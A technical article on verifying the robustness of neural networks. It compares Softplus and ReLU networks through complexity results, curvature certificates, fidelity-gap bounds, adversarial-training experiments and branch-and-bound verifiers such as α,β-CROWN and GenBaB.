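In one direction, the proof translates the network into a statement with exponentials. For example, $y = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ becomes $y(1 + e^x) = e^x$. The same translation works for Softplus, since $y = \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$ with β = 1 is equivalent to $e^y = 1 + e^x$. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also verify Softplus networks.

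The other direction has to express multiplication and exponentials using network units. It obtains the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 from the identity

$$\log x = \mathrm{sigmoid}^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \mathrm{NLReLU}(x),$$

and then multiplies positive numbers by adding their logarithms. At $x = \tfrac12$, for instance, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to $\log\tfrac12 = -0.693$. This construction needs sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU together, so it does not show that verifying Softplus networks is as hard as Tarski's problem. It also produces general verification questions, in which the variables need not stay within a ball.

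### Softplus networks as arithmetic in disguise

For ℓ∞ balls, exact verification of pure Softplus networks is decidable whatever the answer to Tarski's question. To see why, take β = 1 and write every number $x$ in the network as the logarithm of a positive number $X$. Adding $x$ and $y$ then multiplies $X$ and $Y$, and a rational weight becomes a rational power. A bias $b$ becomes multiplication by $e^b$. Softplus simply adds 1, because

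$$\mathrm{Softplus}(x) = \log(1 + X).$$

Whether the ball contains a violation can therefore be expressed with polynomial equations and inequalities whose only irrational constant is $e$ or a root of $e$. Tarski's method for real arithmetic reduces these to the signs of polynomials in that constant with integer coefficients. Because $e$ and its roots are transcendental, such a polynomial is zero only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing the constant to enough digits determines the polynomial's sign.

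For example, take the margin $2 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1.8. A violation requires $1 + X \ge e^2$, where $X = e^x$. Since $X$ is at most $e^{1.8}$, the left side is at most 7.05. The right side is about 7.39, so the network is robust.

This argument doesn't extend to ℓ2 balls, because their definition involves squares of logarithms. It doesn't extend to deep sigmoid networks either, because a sigmoid layer outputs $X/(1 + X)$ rather than its logarithm, and the next layer takes the exponential of that output. Sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer avoid this second exponential, which fits an earlier result, cited by Isac and colleagues, that verifying them is decidable.

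A decidable problem can still be hard to solve. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problems that reduce to it in polynomial time form the class ∃ℝ. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) places ∃ℝ between NP and PSPACE. No one has proved that ∃ℝ differs from NP, but most researchers consider it unlikely that they are equal, partly because solutions with real coordinates may have no short description.

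*Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) shows that reachability is ∃ℝ-complete when the activation is any non-linear polynomial. With squares, for instance, a network can multiply two numbers, since $ab = \tfrac12\bigl((a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2\bigr)$. The paper also shows that reachability is ∃ℝ-hard for the exponential function and various sigmoidal activations, and at least NP-hard for almost all suitable activations. It is less clear whether problems with sigmoid networks belong to ∃ℝ, because polynomials can't express the sigmoid function, as *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) notes for training.

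For Softplus, the translation into logarithms also works in reverse. The equation $XY = Z$ becomes $z = x + y$, and $X + Y = Z$ becomes

$$z = x + \mathrm{Softplus}(y - x).$$

A Softplus network can compute the linear terms exactly, because $\mathrm{Softplus}(t) - \mathrm{Softplus}(-t) = t$. We can break any system of polynomial equations into additions and multiplications, and write each real number as the difference of two positive numbers. Reachability with linear conditions on several outputs is therefore ∃ℝ-hard for Softplus networks. The same problem for ReLU networks is in NP, so Softplus makes exact reachability harder unless NP = ∃ℝ.

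This extra difficulty depends on equations that must hold exactly. In a bounded region, a small tolerance brings the problem back to NP.

### Why the smooth certificates are fast

The curvature certificates take polynomial time because they don't have to reach the true distance. On the hard networks, they fall far short of it. In the ℓ2 version of the reduction, with β = 20$nm$, the margin at the centre of the cube is slightly below $nm/2$ and its slope there is almost zero. The units at $x_i = \tfrac12$ bend the margin downwards with a curvature of $10nm^2$. The closed-form certificate is therefore about

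$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot nm/2}{10nm^2}} = \frac1{\sqrt{10m}},$$

while the corners of the cube are at a distance of $\sqrt n/2$. For 100 variables and 420 clauses, the certified radius is about 0.015 and the corners are 5 away. Optimising over the multiplier η does not help, because the dual value cannot exceed η times the margin at the centre, and η is at most $1/(10nm^2)$.

How hard a network is to certify depends on its curvature multiplied by the squared radius of the ball, compared with the margin. A large curvature alone doesn't make it hard. If we stretch the inputs by a factor of 10, the curvature falls by a factor of 100, but the ball we need to certify becomes 10 times wider, so the product and the problem stay the same.

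By this measure, hard networks can be much closer to the easy ones than the example suggests. If we replace the weight $m$ on each distance $d_i$ with $k_i$, the number of clauses that contain variable $i$, rounding still never lowers $y$, but the weights add up to only $3m$. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish a maximum of 0 from one of about $-m/8$ or lower. The network can therefore tolerate an error proportional to $m$, and a fixed sharpness of β = 120 is enough for formulas of any size.

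If we also stretch the axis of $x_i$ by a factor of about $\sqrt{k_i}$, the downward curvature at the centre is 60 in every direction. With a suitable constant score for class A, the margin at the centre is about $1.4m$. The certified radius is then about $0.21\sqrt m$, and the corners are at distance $0.87\sqrt m$. We can verify robustness within the certified radius by evaluating the margin and its gradient once, but deciding robustness at about four times that radius is NP-hard.

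Singla and Feizi contrast the NP-completeness of ReLU verification with the exact answers their method can give for smooth networks. This compares the worst case for ReLU with favourable cases for smooth activations, but ReLU networks have favourable cases too. If no unit can switch on or off within the ball, the margin is linear there and its minimum is easy to compute exactly.

| | ReLU | Softplus |
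|---|---|---|
| Worst case, with a tolerance | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Worst case, exact reachability | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-hard |
| Favourable case | few units can switch within the ball | low curvature for the radius and margin |

In their experiments, how often exact certificates were obtained depended on training. They were very rare for deep sigmoid networks trained without a curvature penalty and much more frequent when the same activation was used with one.

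## How far does a Softplus network depart from the ReLU network it replaces?

A curvature certificate holds for the Softplus network whose curvature bound was used to compute it. Some engineers train a network with Softplus from the start, as Singla and Feizi did. Such a network has no ReLU original, so the certificate covers the network in use, and the only drawback is a possible change in accuracy. Others replace every ReLU in a trained network with Softplus and keep the weights. The two networks then compute different functions, so a radius that is safe for one may be unsafe for the other. The fidelity gap, the largest difference between their outputs over the inputs considered, determines whether a certificate for the Softplus network also holds for the original.

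### The error of a single unit

At every input, the two activations differ by

$$\mathrm{Softplus}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac1\beta \log\bigl(1 + e^{-\beta|x|}\bigr).$$

Softplus with parameter $\beta$ is always greater than ReLU, and the difference is largest at $x = 0$, where it equals $\log(2)/\beta$, or about $0.693/\beta$. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove this bound in *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* because they need a strictly convex substitute for ReLU in controllers for vehicles and power grids.

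The error shrinks quickly as the input moves away from zero. At β = 10, it is 0.069 at zero, 0.031 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.0007 at a distance of 0.5. Replacing ReLU with Softplus therefore matters mainly for units whose inputs are within a few multiples of $1/\beta$ of zero.

Near zero, the slope of Softplus can differ from ReLU's by almost 1/2, however large the sharpness parameter β is. Raising β only narrows the range of inputs where this happens.

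### How the error grows through the layers

Let the vector $e^{(k)}$ bound the size of the difference between the two networks at each unit of layer $k$. The weighted sums entering the next layer then differ by at most $|W|e^{(k)}$, where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute weights. Softplus has a slope of at most 1, so it doesn't enlarge this difference, but it adds its own error of up to $\log(2)/\beta$. Therefore

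$$e^{(k+1)} = |W|\,e^{(k)} + \frac{\log 2}{\beta},$$

starting from $e^{(0)} = 0$, with the last term added to every entry. The output layer has no activation, so only the first term applies there. Cui and colleagues derive this bound for networks whose hidden weights are all positive, where the Softplus output is never below the ReLU output. With weights of both signs, the absolute values are necessary and the error can go either way.

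For 100 hidden units with output weights of size 0.1, the bound on the output error is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.693/\beta = 6.93/\beta$. To keep this bound below 0.1, β has to be about 69, which makes the curvature bound of each unit, β/4, about 17.

This calculation ignores that every Softplus unit overestimates ReLU. If 50 of the output weights are positive and 50 are negative, the two groups contribute errors of opposite sign, and the output error lies between $-3.47/\beta$ and $3.47/\beta$. A β of about 35 is then enough.

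In deep networks the bound can become too large to be useful. Suppose a network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and random weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/1024}$, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. The absolute weights entering each unit add up to about 36, so each further layer multiplies the bound on the earlier error by 36. The bound at the output is about $33{,}600/\beta$, and reducing it to 0.1 would require a β of about 336,000.

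Bounding the ℓ2 length of the whole error vector gives a much tighter result here. At a layer with $n$ units, this length is at most $\|W\|$ times its previous value, plus $\sqrt n \log(2)/\beta$. The random matrices stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 2.8, so the bound at the output falls to about $370/\beta$. The unit-by-unit bound is larger because it assumes that the signs of the errors match those of the next layer's weights for every unit at once.

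Both bounds also assume that every unit is at its kink. Within a small ball, many ReLU units have inputs that stay at least $d$ from zero. Each of these units adds at most $\log(1 + e^{-\beta d})/\beta$ to the gap. For $\beta = 100$ and $d = 0.1$, that is less than a millionth, compared with 0.0069 for a unit at the kink. A fidelity gap computed for one ball can therefore be far smaller than one that holds for all inputs.

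### Stacked layers and centred Softplus

A chain of single units with weight 1 and no bias shows how the error accumulates. After $n$ ReLU units, the output is just $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. After $n$ Softplus units, it is

$$\frac1\beta \log\bigl(n + e^{\beta x}\bigr).$$

At $x = 0$, a chain of $n$ Softplus units outputs $\log(n+1)/\beta$, while the ReLU chain outputs 0. Srinivas and colleagues identify this drift as an obstacle to using small $\beta$ in deep networks. For ten layers the drift is $2.40/\beta$, while the layer-by-layer bound is $6.93/\beta$. The drift grows more slowly than the bound because each layer moves the value further above the kink at 0, and Softplus approximates ReLU more closely at larger values.

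To remove the drift, Srinivas and colleagues subtract the value at zero. The result is centred Softplus:

$$\frac1\beta \log\left(\frac{1 + e^{\beta x}}{2}\right).$$

A chain of these units gives exactly 0 at $x = 0$, whatever its length. Each unit approaches ReLU as β grows and the line $x/2$ as β approaches zero, whereas ordinary Softplus goes to infinity as β approaches zero.

Centring removes the error at zero but makes each unit too low by $\log(2)/\beta$ far from zero. The table gives the output of a ten-layer chain at β = 1.

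| Input | ReLU | Softplus | Centred Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 2.30 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 3.11 |

When replacing ReLU in a trained network, ordinary Softplus is usually closer to the original than centred Softplus if β is large enough that few units are near their kinks. Centring, which subtracts a constant from every unit, is more useful when training from the start, because the weights can adapt to it. It does not change which functions a network with biases can represent, since changing the next layer's biases has the same effect.

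Others have also shifted Softplus down to bring its average output closer to zero. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) describes a parametric version, $a(\log(1 + e^x) - b)$, with recommended values $a = 1.5$ and $b = \log 2$. With these values, it is centred Softplus at β = 1, multiplied by 1.5. The factor of 1.5 raises the slope at zero from 0.5 to 0.75, so a signal near zero shrinks less from layer to layer.

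### The trade-off between error and curvature

For one Softplus unit, the largest error is $\log(2)/\beta$ and the curvature bound is $\beta/4$. Their product is $\log(2)/4$, or about 0.17, for every $\beta$, so halving the error doubles the curvature bound.

Another way of smoothing the kink does slightly better. *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020) proposes SmeLU, which joins the two straight pieces of ReLU with a parabola. If the parabola covers the inputs from $-w$ to $w$, the function there is

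$$\frac{(x + w)^2}{4w}.$$

If SmeLU's curved part has half-width $w$, its second derivative there is $1/(2w)$ and its error at zero is $w/4$, so their product is 1/8. Outside the curved part, SmeLU equals ReLU. With a curvature bound of 2.5, SmeLU has a largest error of 0.05 and no error more than 0.2 from the kink. Softplus with the same curvature bound has a largest error of 0.069 and is still off by 0.013 at that distance.

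For any function that stays at or above ReLU, the product of the largest error and the largest second derivative is at least 1/8. If such a function $h$ has the value $e$ at zero and a second derivative of at most $\kappa$, then $h(t) + h(-t)$ is at most $2e + \kappa t^2$. It is also at least $t$, because $h$ is at least $t$ at $t$ and at least 0 at $-t$. Choosing $t = 1/(2\kappa)$ gives $e \ge 1/(8\kappa)$. If errors in both directions are acceptable, lowering SmeLU by half its largest error reduces the product to 1/16, and the same argument shows that this is the minimum. Lowering Softplus by half its largest error gives about 0.087. Replacing Softplus with a better activation can therefore reduce the product by a factor of less than three, but it can't remove the trade-off between error and curvature.

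The one-unit margin $f(x) = 2 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$, starting from $x = 0$, shows how the trade-off affects certificates. The corresponding ReLU margin reaches zero at $x = 2$. The last column gives the closed-form certificate.

| β | Largest error of the unit | True distance, Softplus | Closed-form certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.855 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 1.991 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 2.000 | 1.48 |
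| 10 | 0.069 | 2.000 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 2.000 | 0.38 |

At β = 10, the Softplus boundary is within a billionth of the ReLU boundary, but the certificate covers only about half the distance. Optimising over the multiplier, as Singla and Feizi do, raises the certificate only to 1.20.

### Carrying a certificate back to the ReLU network

Let Δ be the fidelity gap of the margin over a ball. At every point of the ball, the ReLU margin is at least the Softplus margin minus Δ. The ReLU network is therefore robust throughout the ball if the Softplus margin exceeds Δ everywhere in it. In the closed-form certificate, this means replacing $f(x)$ with $f(x) - \Delta$:

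$$r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2K\,(f(x) - \Delta)}}{K}.$$

Here $g$ is the length of the Softplus margin's gradient at $x$ and $K$ is its curvature bound. If Δ is larger than $f(x)$, the method certifies nothing.

Without this correction, a certificate that is valid for the Softplus network can be false for the ReLU network. In the earlier example with the margin $\max(x_1, x_2) - 1$, the Softplus network at β = 1 has a certified ℓ2 radius of 2.97 around (3, 2). The point (1, 1) is inside that radius, at a distance of 2.24. The Softplus margin there is 0.69, but the ReLU margin is 0, which counts as a violation.

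The next table applies the correction to this example, using bounds that a program can compute for any network. The curvature bound comes from weight norms and the fidelity gap from absolute weights.

| β | Bound on the fidelity gap | Radius for the Softplus network | Radius for the ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 1.59 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

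At β = 1, the gap between the two networks takes up most of the margin, and at β = 10, curvature limits the certified radius. The best certified radius for the ReLU network is about 0.71, near β = 3, which is only slightly more than the 0.62 certified directly from the product of weight norms, without a Softplus network.

The bound in the table is three times the true fidelity gap, which is $\log(2)/\beta$. The second and third units together still give exactly $x_2$, so their errors cancel. Using the true gap instead raises the ReLU radius at β = 1 from 0.26 to 1.24.

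In a network with one hidden layer, the gap and the curvature come from different units. Only units with a negative weight in the margin bend it downwards, and they make the Softplus margin lower than the ReLU margin, which cannot invalidate a certificate for the ReLU network. Units with a positive weight make the Softplus margin higher, which adds to the gap. The only unit in $2 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$ has a negative weight, so all the certificates in the table for that margin also hold for the ReLU version without correction.

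When units of both kinds are present, the best β depends on the radius. Write the gap as $A/\beta$ and the bound on downward curvature as $B\beta$. At radius $r$, together they use up

$$\frac A\beta + \frac12 B\beta r^2$$

of the margin. Ignoring the small effect of β on $f(x)$ and $g$, this cost is smallest at $\beta = \sqrt{2A/B}\,/\,r$, where it equals $r\sqrt{2AB}$.

For the network with 50 output weights of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1, $A = 3.47$ and $B = 1.25$ if each unit's input weights form a vector of length 1. At a radius of 0.1, the best β is about 24 and the error bound is 0.29. At 0.01, the best β is about 235 and the error bound is 0.029.

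A curvature bound is attractive because its error shrinks with the square of the radius. This advantage disappears when the bound is used to certify the original ReLU network, because a smaller radius requires a sharper Softplus. The total error then shrinks only in proportion to the radius, as it does in a Lipschitz certificate.

### Softplus inside trained ReLU networks

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues replaced ReLU with Softplus in large trained networks to study explanation maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a classification. They looked for small changes to an image that would turn its map into a chosen target while leaving the network's output almost the same. Searching by gradient descent requires second derivatives, and those of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist. They therefore ran the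 search on a Softplus copy of the network, then tested the altered images on the original ReLU network.

With a pretrained VGG-16 image classifier, the altered images also worked on the ReLU network. Its explanation maps closely resembled the targets, and its classifications stayed the same. Altering the images changed its output by a median of around 0.001, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of swapping the activation.

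An attack can use a Softplus network that only loosely matches the ReLU network, because running the ReLU network on the altered image shows whether the attack worked. A certificate needs a closer match because it covers every input in a ball.

The 2019 experiments also compared the explanation maps of the original and substitute networks, and the maps agreed well at large β. For most of the networks, the search gradually raised β from 10 to 100. DenseNet-121, an image classifier with 121 layers, needed values from 30 to 300 because its maps at smaller β did not resemble those of the original. This is consistent with errors growing with depth, although the networks also differ in other ways.

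Agreement between gradients is a demanding test because, at any β, a Softplus unit's slope can differ from the ReLU slope near the kink. The results suggest that at large β few important units were close to their kinks on those images. A certificate would require a bound on the difference between the networks over a ball of inputs, which these results do not provide.

Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a β of about 1 to make explanations harder to manipulate. At this value, the explanation maps differ visibly from those of the ReLU network, as intended. The researchers prove that, for a single unit, the Softplus gradient is an average of ReLU gradients over randomly shifted inputs, so a small β smooths out abrupt changes in the gradient. The original ReLU network still classifies the inputs, and the Softplus copy only produces the explanations.

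### Accuracy when training with Softplus

For a network trained with Softplus from the start, we use task accuracy instead of the fidelity gap to measure what is lost. Dombrowski and colleagues, in their 2020 work on robust explanations, trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ReLU and with Softplus at several values of β. They also varied weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

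| Weight decay | ReLU | β = 10 | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.75 | 85.61 | 85.60 | 85.60 | 84.51 |
| 0.0005 | 88.63 | 88.84 | 88.76 | 86.80 | 85.36 |
| 0.005 | 86.10 | 86.13 | 85.44 | 83.35 | 77.60 |

At β = 10, there is no clear loss of accuracy. At the best weight decay, β = 1 lowers accuracy by about two percentage points and reduces the average size of the Hessian from 92 to 28. A small β lowers accuracy much more under strong weight decay, likely because the network then needs larger weights to approximate sharp kinks, and weight decay discourages large weights.

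Rescaling the weights and biases can compensate for any change in β, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that networks trained with different β ended up with weights of similar size. The networks with smaller β were therefore smoother.

Srinivas and colleagues reduced curvature without losing accuracy in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. They used centred Softplus, trained β with a penalty on large values, and limited how far the other layers could stretch their inputs. Curvature in the table is relative to the size of the gradient.

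| Network | Accuracy | Average curvature | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 271 | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 77.3% | 70 | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 89 | 61.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 25 | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 64 | 64.7% |

The "standard" network is a Softplus network with β = 1,000, chosen to imitate ReLU while keeping second derivatives defined. Each unit's output is within 0.0007 of ReLU's. Low curvature alone added only about two points of accuracy under attack, while penalising the gradient added more than twenty. This makes sense for small perturbations, where the slope at the input matters more than how quickly the slope changes.

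Recommendation systems also use smooth activations to reduce differences between the predictions of networks trained on the same data. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) reports that widening the curved region in SmeLU tends to make predictions more reproducible but less accurate. For Softplus, *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* attributes the loss of accuracy to the function moving away from the origin as its transition widens, an offset that centring removes.

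### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Smooth activations can also help a network learn from adversarial examples. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet photographs altered by a one-step attack. They tested it against a 200-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

They first kept ReLU for computing outputs and used the slope of Softplus, with β = 10, only when calculating gradients.

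| Where training used the Softplus slope | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| creating adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The finished network in every row is an ordinary ReLU network, so there is no fidelity gap. Using Softplus for the outputs as well raised accuracy under attack to 38.7 percent. SiLU did best, with 42.3 percent accuracy under attack and 69.7 percent without an attack. The ranking doesn't simply follow the curvature of the activations, since GELU and ELU also beat or matched this version of Softplus.

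Later work found a less consistent benefit. In 2021, Singla and colleagues trained networks against a stronger, ten-step attack and compared ReLU with four smooth activations, not including Softplus. Low curvature mainly reduced overfitting, the gap between accuracy on training and test images. The table shows accuracy under attack for ReLU and for SiLU, the smooth activation with the lowest curvature.

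| Dataset | Activation | Training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.9% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.8% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

SiLU was clearly better on CIFAR-100 at the end of training, but stopping the ReLU network early removed the advantage. On CIFAR-10, SiLU was slightly worse under attack and lost about three points of ordinary accuracy at the end of training.

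Two other results from the same experiments count against smoothness as the explanation. LiSHT, a smooth activation with high curvature, overfitted more than ReLU. Leaky ReLU, which has a kink but a positive slope for negative inputs, overfitted less as the change in slope at the kink shrank. With a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was 4 points, compared with 33 for ReLU.

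A smooth activation does not prevent every failure of adversarial training either. In *catastrophic overfitting*, a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses almost all its resistance to multi-step attacks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues prevented this in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) by adding a penalty based on certified bounds for the outputs. They focused on ReLU networks, then showed that the penalty also prevents the failure in an 18-layer network with Softplus in place of every ReLU.

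## How does this compare with verifying the ReLU network directly?

A direct verifier works on the original ReLU network, so there is no fidelity gap to subtract, and a complete verifier that finishes gives an exact answer. But the search can take exponential time. In practice, how long it takes depends mostly on how many units can switch on or off within the ball.

### Counting the undecided units

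Before searching, a verifier computes a range $[l, u]$ for each unit's input over the whole ball. If $l \ge 0$, the unit is always on, and if $u \le 0$, it is always off. Either way it is linear over the ball, so only units with $l < 0 < u$, which many papers call unstable, can require branching.

The earlier network with margin $\max(x_1, x_2) - 1$ has three units, whose inputs are $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. The table shows their status in ℓ∞ balls around (3, 2).

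| Radius | Range of $x_1 - x_2$ | Range of $x_2$ | Undecided units | Cases to check, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −2 to 4 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | −4 to 6 | −0.5 to 4.5 | 3 | 8 |

The number of linear programs needed in the worst case depends on how many units are undecided, which varies with the radius, so the same network can be trivial to verify at one radius and need a search at another. A network with 10,000 units, 12 of them undecided, needs at most 4,096 linear programs, while one with 100 units, 40 of them undecided, could need about $10^{12}$.

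The mixed-integer linear program described earlier then needs one binary variable $t$ per undecided unit, equal to 0 if the unit is on and 1 if it is off. With the unit's own range in place of the general bound $M$, the conditions on its input $z$ and output $y$ are

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u(1 - t), \quad y \le z - l\,t.$$

A general-purpose solver can then minimise the margin exactly. Narrow ranges help by reducing the number of binary variables and tightening the conditions on those that remain.

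### The triangle relaxation

If $t$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. For an input range of [−1, 1], the last two conditions are $y \le 1 - t$ and $y \le z + t$. Adding them gives

$$y \le \frac{z + 1}{2}.$$

Together with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$, this describes a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The error is largest at $z = 0$, where the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 although the true output is 0. For a range of [−3, 3], the largest error is 1.5.

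In the last hidden layer, the triangle relaxation introduces error only at units with a negative weight in the margin, because the worst case for those units uses the upper side of the triangle. For units with a positive weight, it uses the lower sides, which match ReLU exactly.

The fastest verifiers simplify the problem further. They bound each unit with one line above and one below, then substitute these lines layer by layer until the margin has a lower bound that is linear in the network's input. A single formula gives the minimum of a linear function over an ℓ∞ ball, so a graphics processor can compute thousands of such bounds at once.

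The lower line can be $y = \alpha z$ for any α between 0 and 1, and the choice matters. In the two-number example at radius 1.5, it gives the bound

$$\alpha(x_1 - x_2) + x_2 - 1 \ge \alpha - 0.5.$$

With α = 0, the verifier proves nothing. With α = 1, it obtains 0.5, which is the true minimum.

### Splitting an undecided unit

When the first bound is not positive, branch-and-bound picks an undecided unit, creates one subproblem with the unit on and one with it off, and bounds the margin in each. It then splits again any subproblem whose bound is not positive. The search stops when no such subproblems remain or when it finds a violating input.

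As an example, take the margin

$$f(x) = 0.4 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5)$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.15, at $x = 0.25$. Both units are undecided, and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.225, so the first attempt fails. Splitting the first unit gives:

- off, $x \le 0$: the second unit is now always off too, and the margin is 0.4;
- on, $x \ge 0$: the margin is $0.4 - x + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5)$, whose lower bound is 0.15.

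Both bounds are positive, so one split proves robustness. The second unit is still undecided in the second case, but the relaxation is already exact because the unit's weight is positive. On most problems they solve, good verifiers also finish before splitting every undecided unit.

Mixed-integer solvers use the same kind of search, fixing one binary variable at a time. The leading specialised verifier, α,β-CROWN, replaces their linear programs with bounds computed from straight lines above and below each ReLU. The α refers to the lines' adjustable slopes, and the β to multipliers that add each split's conditions to the bounds.

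### The convex barrier

A tighter relaxation would need fewer splits, but relaxing each unit separately limits how tight it can be. Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that no method in a large family of fast methods is tighter than the best convex relaxation of each layer's activation, which for ReLU is the triangle.

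They then computed this best relaxation exactly, with the tightest range it allows for every unit, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The resulting lower bounds on the distance to a violation were only slightly better than those from a method that needs far less computation. Attacks found violations only at distances 1.5 to 5 times larger than the bounds. Part of that gap could come from attacks missing closer violations, but the bounds also fell well short of exact mixed-integer results.

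*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a stronger result by Baader and colleagues from the same year. The triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds in general for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. In the example at radius 1.5, the lower bound on $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is exact, but the upper bound is 5.5, while the true maximum is 4.5. This error would matter if $\max(x_1, x_2)$ were the score of the rival class.

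Relaxing several units together captures some of the dependence between them. Mao and colleagues proved that this does not remove the barrier, even if the relaxation treats each whole layer as precisely as a convex set can. In their example, the two inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the first layer computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

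The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex set that contains its outputs also contains the midpoint of these two points, (1, 1). The final output at (1, 1) is 0, but the first layer never produces (1, 1), and the true minimum is 1.

In other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large, and considering any fixed number of layers together does not prevent this. The result also holds for non-polynomial activations such as tanh.

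However, multi-neuron relaxations can become exact if we first rewrite the network with a polynomial number of extra ReLU units that leave its function unchanged. No single-neuron relaxation can be made exact this way. Multi-neuron relaxations can also become exact if we divide the input region into convex pieces, and they need fewer pieces than single-neuron relaxations do. Both results are consistent with the NP-hardness of verification, because finding the rewritten network or computing its relaxation may take exponential time.

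### Bounding and splitting Softplus

The same methods work for Softplus. Because Softplus is convex, on any input range it lies below the chord between the endpoints and above each of its tangents. The chord gives a linear upper bound and any tangent gives a linear lower bound. A verifier can adjust the tangent point just as it adjusts α for ReLU.

The difference appears when a neuron's input range is split. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two exactly linear pieces, but Softplus is never exactly linear, so a linear approximation still has some error on each piece. The table gives the largest distance between the function and its chord.

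| Input range | ReLU | Softplus, β = 1 | Softplus, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.431 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.029 |

Before any split, Softplus has a smaller error than ReLU, especially at low β. After splitting, its error on a range of width $w$ is at most $\beta w^2/32$, so halving a narrow range divides the error by about four. To guarantee an error below 0.001 on [−1, 1] with equal pieces, this bound requires 12 pieces at β = 1 and 36 at β = 10. If ten units each needed that accuracy at β = 1, there could be $12^{10}$ combinations, or about $6 \times 10^{10}$, compared with 1,024 for ten undecided ReLU units. Verifying a margin well above zero requires far less accuracy, so the search can stop much earlier.

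The best place to split is also less obvious. For β = 10 and a range of [−1, 3], splitting in the middle, at 1, leaves an error of 0.431 on the left piece. Splitting at 0 reduces the largest error to 0.058.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* by computing good split points in advance. Their method, GenBaB, finds the points that minimise the total area between the upper and lower lines and stores them in a table, which takes one to two minutes for common activations. To choose which unit to split, it estimates how much splitting each candidate would improve the final bound.

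They tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images that a simple bound could verify and images on which an attack succeeded, leaving 100 for each network. The table shows how many images α,β-CROWN verified out of each 100, with and without splitting.

| Activation | 4 layers of 100 units, no splitting | With GenBaB | 4 layers of 500 units, no splitting | With GenBaB |
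|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 58 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 25 | 49 | not tested | not tested |
| Sine | 4 | 60 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU | 44 | 82 | 27 | 39 |

Splitting clearly helps for smooth activations, but less in wider networks and at larger radii. At a radius of 8/255, it raised the number verified for the smaller GELU architecture only from 34 to 35.

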